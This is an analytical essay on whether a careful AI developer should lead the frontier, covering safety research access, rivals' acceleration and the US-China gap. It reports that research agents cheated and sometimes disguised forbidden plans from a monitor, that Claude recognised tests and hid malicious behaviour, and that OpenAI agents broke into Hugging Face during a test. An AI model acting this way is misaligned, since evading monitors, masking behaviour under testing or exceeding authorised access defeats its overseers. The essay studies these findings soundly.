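1. The most serious problems may arise only in models near human level, and researchers can hardly work on them without such a model.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge, and a weak model argues too badly to show whether this helps.
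3. Researchers need to see how methods and behaviours change as models grow, because they are trying to make future models safe.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

A footnote adds that renting a model isn't enough, because a customer can send it questions and read its answers but can't study its internal workings or freely retrain it. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, likewise lists keeping up with capabilities among the company's safety goals, because much of the company's safety work depends on access to frontier models.

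The argument about methods weakens over time. Debate needs a sufficiently capable model, but once such models are freely available, nobody has to be at the frontier to study it. The other three arguments last longer, since each new generation of models may bring problems that the previous one didn't have.

None of the four gains requires a developer to be in first place. Anthropic said it worried that safety-conscious researchers would only ever work with systems "far behind the frontier", and a developer in close second place would avoid that. Anthropic also planned to do some research on small models, deliberately training them to deceive or plan strategically and studying the result. It said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

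### How far behind outsiders are

Outsiders can now do much of what the footnote says they can't, because some developers publish open-weight models. Anyone with enough computing power can download the numbers that make up such a model, study its internal workings and retrain it. But outsiders still lack access to the newest capabilities.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

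The lag varies with the skill and the test. In October it was six to seven months on cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

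These comparisons probably understate an insider's advantage. A developer can study its own model for weeks or months before releasing it, and it has the computing power to retrain large models, which few universities have. Judging by the cybersecurity figure, outsiders may also be furthest behind on some of the abilities that worry governments most.

A four-month lag would matter more if progress became much faster. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months, so by the end of it, outsiders four months behind would still be studying models from the first half. A careful developer in second place would be better off than these outsiders because it would have its own unreleased models to study. If it were two months behind the leader, it would meet new problems about two months late.

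### Automated alignment researchers

Two pieces of Anthropic's research from 2026 help show how much this access matters. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and helping with harmful requests that an attacker has disguised.

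For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It then tried again, using what all five had learned. The rules barred agents from training the small model on a stronger model's answers or on the test questions.

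The best-scoring method for each kind of behaviour also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents because they tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, whereas the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

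Hardly any of this required a frontier developer's private access. The small models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. At the roughly $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues give for each agent, running five agents for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips. Outsiders could have run the experiment as soon as any company, careful or not, had built Opus 4.8 and made it available to rent.

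One part of the work did need inside access, because Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that outsiders could not get. This version had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. But agents also reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in two open models, the larger with 72 billion parameters, so outsiders could study the same question on weaker systems. Sonnet 5 also scored slightly below Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index, so the model doing the research didn't have to be the most capable one available.

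The study can't settle Anthropic's main argument from 2023, because the agents worked only on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no test, either because they are new at the frontier or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. The agents also gave a small example of a problem that comes with ability. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of these the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it, which a much weaker agent probably couldn't have attempted.

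### Reading a model's unspoken concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's other study, was published in July 2026 and examines what happens inside the models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and updates them in a series of layers. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern in those numbers that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce the word later. They can then check which patterns are active while the model is writing something else.

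Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The internal pattern for "nine" appeared in earlier layers and the one for "seven" in later layers, though neither number appeared in the text. These patterns also affect what the model does. After Claude had picked soccer as a sport, the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and Claude named rugby.

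This is useful in safety testing. In some tests, patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed that Claude had recognised that it was being tested. Removing those patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that Claude had otherwise concealed, so a developer that looked only at Claude's answers would have thought it safer than it was.

The discovery itself probably didn't need a frontier model. Most of the experiments used Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in September 2025, and by Epoch's estimate open models would have been about as capable by early 2026. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment, and one of them, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace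 in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Within days of publication, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internal workings, offered the method on 12 open models.

Repeating a discovery is easier than making it. Anthropic may have been first because it employs a large team of specialists and can pay for their computing power. Funding both takes commercial success, but it doesn't require a better model than OpenAI's.

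Anthropic needed its own models to find out that Claude sometimes recognises when it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's ability to hold an idea in mind on request tended to increase with model size, which supports the argument that researchers need to watch how behaviour changes with scale.

The two studies suggest that outsiders can invent and test many safety methods on open models, and that inside access matters most for examining a new model before its release. This evidence is limited, because both studies come from one company and developers may keep their most frontier-specific safety work private. The best research argument for putting a careful developer first is that only the leader can examine the world's most capable model before its release. If a careless developer leads, everyone else has to rely on it to look for new problems, or wait until it releases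 the model and hope that rented access is enough to find them.

### How the race to the top works

A careful developer in second place could still reduce the danger from the leader's models if it could persuade the leader to examine them properly. The race to the top is meant to give it this influence. According to Amodei, the race works through published safety methods, detailed risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry, and competition for staff.

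In his most specific example, he writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

A company can become interested in X without adopting it, and nobody can check the claim because the passage doesn't name X. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

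If Amodei's account is right, it also predicts which practices will spread. A rival should copy a safety practice when losing recruits would cost it more than the practice does. An outside audit may cost a few million dollars, and one excellent researcher could be worth that much. Delaying a flagship model by three months would cost far more, so few companies would do it to attract job applicants. The race to the top should therefore spread cheap, visible precautions much more readily than slower development.

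Pressure from competition for recruits who care about safety should work best between companies that want the same people. It has little effect on developers that don't compete for those recruits or don't mind losing them, and these are the developers it would do the most good to influence. For example, it may do little to change xAI, which got an F for safety from the Future of Life Institute.

Published methods don't depend on recruits in the same way. Nanda writes in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues that he would like to replicate Anthropic's technique and use it when auditing Google's Gemini. He expects it to be moderately useful, mainly for suggesting problems to investigate, and to raise many false alarms. This is a statement of intent, but it shows a published method reaching a direct competitor. He would presumably be just as interested if the method had come from a university.

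Amodei says that a leader can pull others upward "with more force" but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that a leader can show that a practice doesn't prevent a company from competing. If a company in fifth place admits outside inspectors, its rivals can blame the inspectors for its position, but they can't do that with a company that is ahead of them. A leader may also attract more of the job candidates whom other companies want. Both reasons apply almost as well to a developer that shares first place.

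### The spread of frontier safety policies

The longest record of possible copying concerns frontier safety policies, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and says what safeguards it will have in place before its models reach them. In March 2023, Anthropic said it would soon make public commitments of this kind. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and other frontier developers followed:

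| Developer | First policy of this kind | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was preparing an AI safety summit and wanted companies to publish their safety policies |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The British summit had taken place the month before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A second summit, in Seoul, began four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | A deadline agreed at Seoul fell that month |
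| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | A deadline agreed at Seoul fell that month |

Government pressure best explains why Meta and xAI published safety policies. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish such policies before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs within about a week of that deadline, 17 months after Anthropic published its own. Google DeepMind published its policy just before the Seoul summit, which suggests that the summit at least sped up its release.

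OpenAI is the developer most likely to have copied Anthropic. It published its Preparedness Framework, which has the same basic structure as Anthropic's policy, three months after that policy and well before the Seoul promise. But OpenAI had already announced a policy on catastrophic risks in October 2023, shortly before the British summit. METR, then called ARC Evals, was also promoting such policies, so the two companies may have drawn partly on the same source. OpenAI would probably have published something without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later or in a different form.

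Anthropic may also have influenced the others indirectly, even if Meta and xAI cared only about the deadline. Governments could ask 16 companies for a kind of document that already existed, and its existence made it harder to argue that no company could write one.

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available in September 2023, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2, so the practice that has spread furthest came from a close follower. It might have spread faster from a leader, but the case fits thezvi's claim that a company can race to the top from second place.

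It is harder to say how much the spread achieved. thezvi objects that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. If he is right, copying it leaves everyone inadequately protected. He also thinks xAI or Meta could probably satisfy any requirement for risk reports on paper while ignoring its purpose. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside the policy it actually uses.

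A defender can reply that a weak policy is easier to strengthen than a missing one, and that a published promise gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to. This is fair, but it assumes that standards will rise, and developers have also weakened some of their pledges. Rivals that follow a leader when it tightens its policy may also follow when it loosens it.

### Embedded evaluators

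A more recent test came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei used his first pacing essay to commit Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

This looks more like copying than the safety policies do. OpenAI promised the same practice almost immediately and presented its promise as a response to Anthropic's. The White House Accord recommends similar steps, but it came at the end of the month, so it can't have been OpenAI's formal reason. Both companies may still have expected the government to act.

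OpenAI also had its own reasons to want outside scrutiny. During a security test in July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and METR had published an independent investigation of the attack in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after the company's response to the attack. A serious accident may therefore have done more for safety at OpenAI than Anthropic's example did, though the example probably still influenced which remedy OpenAI chose and how soon it announced it.

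The two companies were also nearly tied that autumn, so this is at most an example of a joint leader having influence. We can't tell from it whether a clear lead would have made Anthropic more persuasive.

The evaluators have less access than either company promised. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. In December, thezvi praised both companies for letting evaluators in, but said neither was giving them fully employee-like access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. If OpenAI is matching Anthropic, it has little reason to give evaluators more access than Anthropic actually does.

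More complete access would also weaken the research argument for leading. Evaluators who could study a leader's unreleased models as freely as its own staff can would not need to work for the leader, or for any developer. They could look for new dangers before release even if the leader were careless, as long as it gave them access. But the leader has trade secrets to protect, which is a reason to expect that it won't give access willingly.

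### When safety work reassures too much

A developer's safety work can also do harm by making its models look safer than they are. Governments, customers and employees are less likely to object to a company with famous safety researchers, so they may let it build things they would otherwise have stopped.

Visible safety work can raise the overall risk of a disaster if it reassures governments so much that they block fewer dangerous releases. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if its developer releases it, and governments block half of all such releases, so the overall risk is 5%. If safety work reassures governments and they block only a quarter, it lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the danger of a release below about 6.7%. If it cuts that danger to 8%, the overall risk rises to 6%, even though the model is safer.

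Anthropic's summary of its work on automated researchers sounds better than the results. Anthropic writes that Claude found fixes for all ten kinds of bad behaviour "without degrading capabilities". In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that the corrected models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. With so few test questions, none of the drops was statistically clear, so the methods passed. Chen and colleagues say the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that nothing changed. Anthropic leaves this out of the summary, though it does warn there that the methods may have damaged abilities it didn't measure.

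Safety research also produces bad news. Anthropic published the finding that Claude can recognise a test and hide malicious behaviour, even though this is a reason to trust the company's other safety tests less. thezvi, a tough judge of the company, says that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often reveal embarrassing or alarming things. It is also doubtful that governments pay much attention to how good a company's safety team is. If they don't, improving the team makes models safer but does little to reassure anyone.

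The danger of false reassurance is probably greatest when the leading developer has a reputation for care. People already want its products, and its reputation gives them a respectable reason to stop worrying about the risks. A company that nobody trusts can't reassure anyone, even if it does a lot of safety work.

### What success does to judgement

A developer needs money to stay at the frontier, and that need may affect how it interprets evidence of danger. A company that tells investors its product may be too dangerous to build will struggle to raise billions from them. Even when everyone is honest, people who depend on a project's success tend to find the arguments for continuing more convincing, and those who aren't convinced may leave, as Coxon did.

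This is a serious problem for Anthropic's plan because the plan depends on judgement. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that safe AI might turn out to be practically impossible, and that its role would then be to sound the alarm and help halt development. It added that in such a world, safety might look easy until very powerful systems exist, so it promised to assume it could be in that world until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In his November essay, Amodei writes that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he would notice if he were wrong.

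Amodei answers such doubts by pointing to Anthropic's record of commercial sacrifices, but thezvi says that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Giving up some revenue is also much easier than concluding that the whole business should stop. Embedded evaluators could help with that judgment because their income need not depend on it, but only if they can publish what they find.

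A follower would still have this problem, because it also needs investors and customers and may have to promise them more to make up for being behind. The objection is therefore more an argument against building frontier models for profit at all than against leading. A non-profit institute that studied open-weight models would avoid most of the commercial pressure, but it would work about four months behind the frontier and have no unreleased model of its own to hold back.

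## How a careful developer can speed up its rivals

Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but he doesn't say by how much. However carefully a leading developer treats its own models, it can speed up its rivals by proving that something is possible, prompting them to release sooner, letting its methods spread, attracting money to the whole industry and convincing others that they are in a race.

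### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams from across the company onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, citing the New York Times. By January, Google had called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year, according to company slides described in the Deccan Herald.

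*The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that Google launched a test of its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, days after Pichai had promised investors a release "very soon". Microsoft had planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT the next day, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. The timing is the only evidence that Google wanted to launch before Microsoft. The evidence that Google was responding to ChatGPT is much stronger, because the reports describe managers reassigning staff in response to it.

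ChatGPT probably sped up Google's products more than its underlying technology. Google already had capable language models, and it mainly learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted to use one. But teams that move to AI products also do research, so ChatGPT probably sped up the technology too.

Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022. By its own 2023 account, it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. This kept Anthropic from starting a rush to release chatbots, but OpenAI started one later that year with ChatGPT.

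### Code red at OpenAI

Three years later, OpenAI was the one reacting to Google. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared his own code red. *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (Edwards, 2025) describes a leaked memo in which Altman delayed advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) also names Anthropic and Meta among the rivals that worried OpenAI.

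OpenAI may also have brought forward its next model, GPT-5.2. *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cites people familiar with the company's plans, who said that pressure from competitors had moved the planned release from later in December to the 9th. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says that some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

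Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red explained GPT-5.2's release date. She said the code red helped with the release but that the model had been in the works for many months (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably finished it before Altman's memo. Even if the anonymous sources are right, Google's release brought GPT-5.2 forward by less than three weeks. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared (Windows Central, *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*).

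A second documented case concerns safety commitments. Anthropic's original scaling policy required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures, a requirement that PC Gamer quotes. The company dropped it in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Frontier Voices. He cited rivals' progress in general, not a particular release. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's own progress gives its rivals an excuse to drop their commitments.

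Developers have a strong financial reason to respond quickly to each other's releases. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Yet releases can also coincide by chance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November 2026, as Zvi noted, but they release models so often that the timing alone is very weak evidence that they were reacting to each other.

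### How methods and proofs spread

Rivals can learn from a release which research is worth doing. Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, gives the example of an OpenAI model that could insert text into the middle of a passage, although models of its kind write only from beginning to end. Knowing that the feature existed was enough for an outside researcher to guess that OpenAI might have done it by moving the middle of each training text to the end.

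Gemini 3 may have provided a more valuable clue, because Google's researchers said they had improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Kahn reports that this surprised people who thought developers had little left to gain from that stage. A rival about to move its researchers off pretraining would now have a reason to keep them on it, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI changed its research plans as a result.

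A developer can speed up its rivals by publishing its research. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it in the first GPT model the following year. Safety research can spread in the same way. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They were trying to make AI do what people want, and OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT. A race to the top relies on developers publishing their safety methods, which will sometimes also help rivals build better products.

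Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Amodei did so when he left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. It is hard to say how much either move sped up the field, because nobody can easily separate what a person learned at one company from what they would have worked out at the next.

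A rival can also learn from a model without reading a paper or hiring anyone. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a version of a small Meta model, on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. This is a cheap way to copy a model's behaviour, but it helps a laggard catch up more than it helps anyone overtake the leader. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched the company's Mythos models at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first had such models in February. The eight-month gap fits copying and independent progress equally well.

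### Money and talk of a race

A developer that earns a lot from AI encourages investors to fund other developers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI planned to delay its share listing until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic's. If investors welcomed Anthropic's listing, OpenAI could expect to raise money more easily.

Anthropic also pays SpaceX, which owns its rival xAI, for computing power. It expects these payments to reach about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. xAI can't use the chips while Anthropic rents them, but SpaceX can spend the income on more chips.

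Competition could instead make the industry less attractive to investors. People who defended the release of Claude 3 argued that a monopoly on the best model would let OpenAI charge high prices and attract enormous investment, while an equal competitor would reduce its profits. Prices have indeed fallen: the investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance dropped 97% in less than two years, according to TechCentral.ie. But a Morningstar analyst expects total spending to hold up even if prices fall another 90%, provided that usage keeps growing at its current pace. Anthropic can therefore take customers from OpenAI while helping to enlarge the market for both.

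Developers may also speed up their rivals by how they talk about the race. In a 2026 text on AI leadership, Anthropic called the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to expect American companies to race. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, from his thezvi newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz supports restricting chip exports to China but thinks such adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

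Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI similarly complains about how Anthropic talks about its American rivals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list of Anthropic's racing behaviour, which includes a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". This comment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote about influencing others from behind. Rivals also learn from it that Anthropic won't settle for second place.

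This is the least well documented of the five effects. Altman's memo shows how OpenAI reacted to a product, but no comparable evidence shows a developer speeding up because of a rival's rhetoric. The rhetoric may also accurately describe what companies already intend. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, which would help if developers wrongly believed that their rivals were determined to race.

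### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024, Anthropic released the Claude 3 models and announced that the strongest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. This upset people in the AI safety community who believed the company had promised not to push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, had come away from a conversation with Amodei believing the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Others said they had heard similar things from Anthropic staff around 2022.

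Anthropic's public statements had been less definite. In its 2023 essay on its core views, it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its scaling policy, published that September, made further development depend on safety measures but did not commit the company to staying behind others. When someone asked after the launch, Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art.

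One Anthropic employee called the affair an honest miscommunication, saying that staff had shared thoughts about strategy, listeners had taken them for commitments, and the misunderstanding had grown as people repeated it. Critics replied that the company had gained money, recruits and goodwill from its cautious image and should have corrected any misunderstanding. There is good evidence that many people believed the company had made a commitment, but whether Amodei made a promise depends on what was said in a private conversation.

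Some critics of the Claude 3 release cared mainly about whether it broke a promise, which is a different harm from speeding up a race. In an informal poll on a forum where people debated it, most respondents did not think the release had increased the risk from AI. Several participants considered Claude 3 roughly equal to GPT-4, which was already a year old, and expected OpenAI to be preparing something better.

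Riggs examined how the release of Claude 3 might do harm. If OpenAI brought its next model forward by three months, it would have to shorten some part of the work. The new model had to beat Claude 3, so OpenAI couldn't easily cut training and might cut safety testing or product development instead. It might also give capability research new chips and staff that would otherwise have gone to alignment. But Riggs doubted Claude 3 would make OpenAI release any sooner, and guessed that any clues in the model would bring advanced AI forward by three months at worst. He also thought Anthropic's presence at the frontier had led OpenAI to do more safety work.

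OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3, so it did not obviously rush that model. This fits Riggs's view, but OpenAI might have taken even longer without the competition. It also released other models in between, and outsiders can't tell how it divided its chips and staff.

### Are chips and money the real limit?

Someone who thinks one developer changes little can point to the limited supply of chips. Each new generation of models generally needs more computing power, and factories can make only so many chips in a year. If Anthropic didn't exist, other developers would presumably have bought most of the chips it uses, and the field would then have progressed at about the same rate.

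Suppose that other developers would use 100 units of computing power without Anthropic, and that Anthropic buys 20. If the supply is fixed, its rivals are left with 80 and the total stays at 100. If manufacturers respond by producing 10 more units, the rivals have 90 and the total is 110. The rivals keep their 100 only if manufacturers produce all 20 more, for a total of 120. Anthropic's buying doesn't give its rivals more chips in any of these cases, and it slows them down if supply is tight.

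The supply of chips and power is probably close to fixed over a few months but much less so over several years, because factories and power stations take time to build. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025, according to TechCentral.ie, and commitments that large give suppliers a reason to expand. Limited supply is therefore a better reason to expect little change from one release this year than from a decade of competition.

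The supply of chips limits only some of these effects. OpenAI didn't need more chips to release a finished GPT-5.2 a couple of weeks early. A published method can let a rival get more out of the chips it already has, and proof that something works saves the computing power the rival would have used on dead ends. A company can also drop a safety commitment because its rivals are ahead, regardless of the supply of chips.

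### What would settle it

To measure acceleration, an investigator would need the release dates each developer had planned before a rival's launch and the actual release dates. The investigator would also need to know how the developer divided its staff and chips between capability and safety work, and how many days it spent on testing. Memos like Altman's provide a little of this information, but usually only when someone leaks them.

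Outsiders can't verify a delay from a company's announcement alone. In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining starts. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and its rivals could record both dates.

Another measure is perplexity in pretraining, which is how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. If every developer published such a curve, investigators could check whether progress speeds up after a rival's surprise release. The curves would not show improvements from later stages of training, and investigators would have to allow for projects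 already under way. The best test would be a release delayed by a fault or a late delivery of chips, since the delay would be unrelated to rivals' plans.

### Early and late acceleration

Even a good measurement of the effect of ChatGPT's release might be a poor guide to the effect of a similar release later. In 2023, getting a better chatbot a few months early did not by itself make the next one arrive much faster. Once AI does most AI research, each improvement will help produce the next, so getting one early could also bring later ones forward.

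In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the capability gain takes about three months, giving people that long to study the new systems and react. Competition that shortens this half by a month removes a third of that time, while competition that only starts the scenario a month earlier leaves it unchanged. An earlier start could even slow the later stages, because developers would reach them with fewer chips, although safety researchers would also have had less time to prepare.

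Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares his proposed waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. On this view, hurrying by a few weeks matters far more now than it did when Google rushed to launch Bard.

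A developer that uses its best model to automate research may speed up its rivals even without releasing the model. Rivals can't test or copy an unreleased model, but they may still hear that the automation is working. In September 2026, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. A rival that believes this has a reason to automate its own research as fast as it can.

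## Who would lead if a careful developer stepped back

A developer that stopped building frontier models would no longer push its rivals to move faster, but someone else would take the lead. People who defend leading say the replacement would be less careful, so the world would be no safer. The replacement they have in mind is sometimes another American company and sometimes China.

### An American replacement

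In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index that combines many tests, the highest score of any public model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. If Anthropic had stepped back that week, an American rival would have led, most likely OpenAI.

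The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a safety grade only slightly below Anthropic's. If those grades are roughly right, the leader would be only slightly less careful if OpenAI replaced Anthropic. The argument against stepping back is stronger when applied to several careful developers leaving together, because Meta or xAI might then lead, and both scored much lower. It is also stronger if OpenAI would behave worse with a clear lead than it does now, but safety grades can't measure that.

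If a careful developer stepped back, another would certainly take its place. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests the race is unlikely to ease soon, with so many developers building models near the frontier. But in a field that crowded, it matters less which of several similar companies comes first.

### How far behind China is

Amodei has written that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", meaning projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

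People measure the American lead in two main ways. Some work out how long ago American models were as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, and CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does it with 16 benchmarks. Others compare scores directly. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) covers a Stanford University report that does this, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covers one by Bloomberg Intelligence.

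The Chinese company DeepSeek has also estimated how far its V4 model trails, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports the view of Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

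| Estimate | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | 2.7% in score |
| DeepSeek, on V4 | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, on V4 | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Fedasiuk, on Kimi K3 | July 2026 or soon after | A matter of weeks |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | 3% in score |
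| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Could grow to 9 months |

A lead of 3% can be compatible with a lead of eight months, because months of progress may add only a few points when models already answer most questions correctly. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

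The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's tests it looked like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but its estimate is probably the better one because it committed to its tests in advance and some of them were secret.

Kimi K3 also looked stronger at first than it did later. The day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead "is gone". A week later, the British and American governments' testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The tests covered only cybersecurity,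 but Moonshot's next model was also well behind on the broader index in November.

The American lead is therefore probably six to nine months. That is longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies, so one of them could step back without putting China first. The danger of a Chinese lead is a reason to worry about slowing every American developer, but it is little help in deciding which of them should lead.

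### How much China depends on American progress

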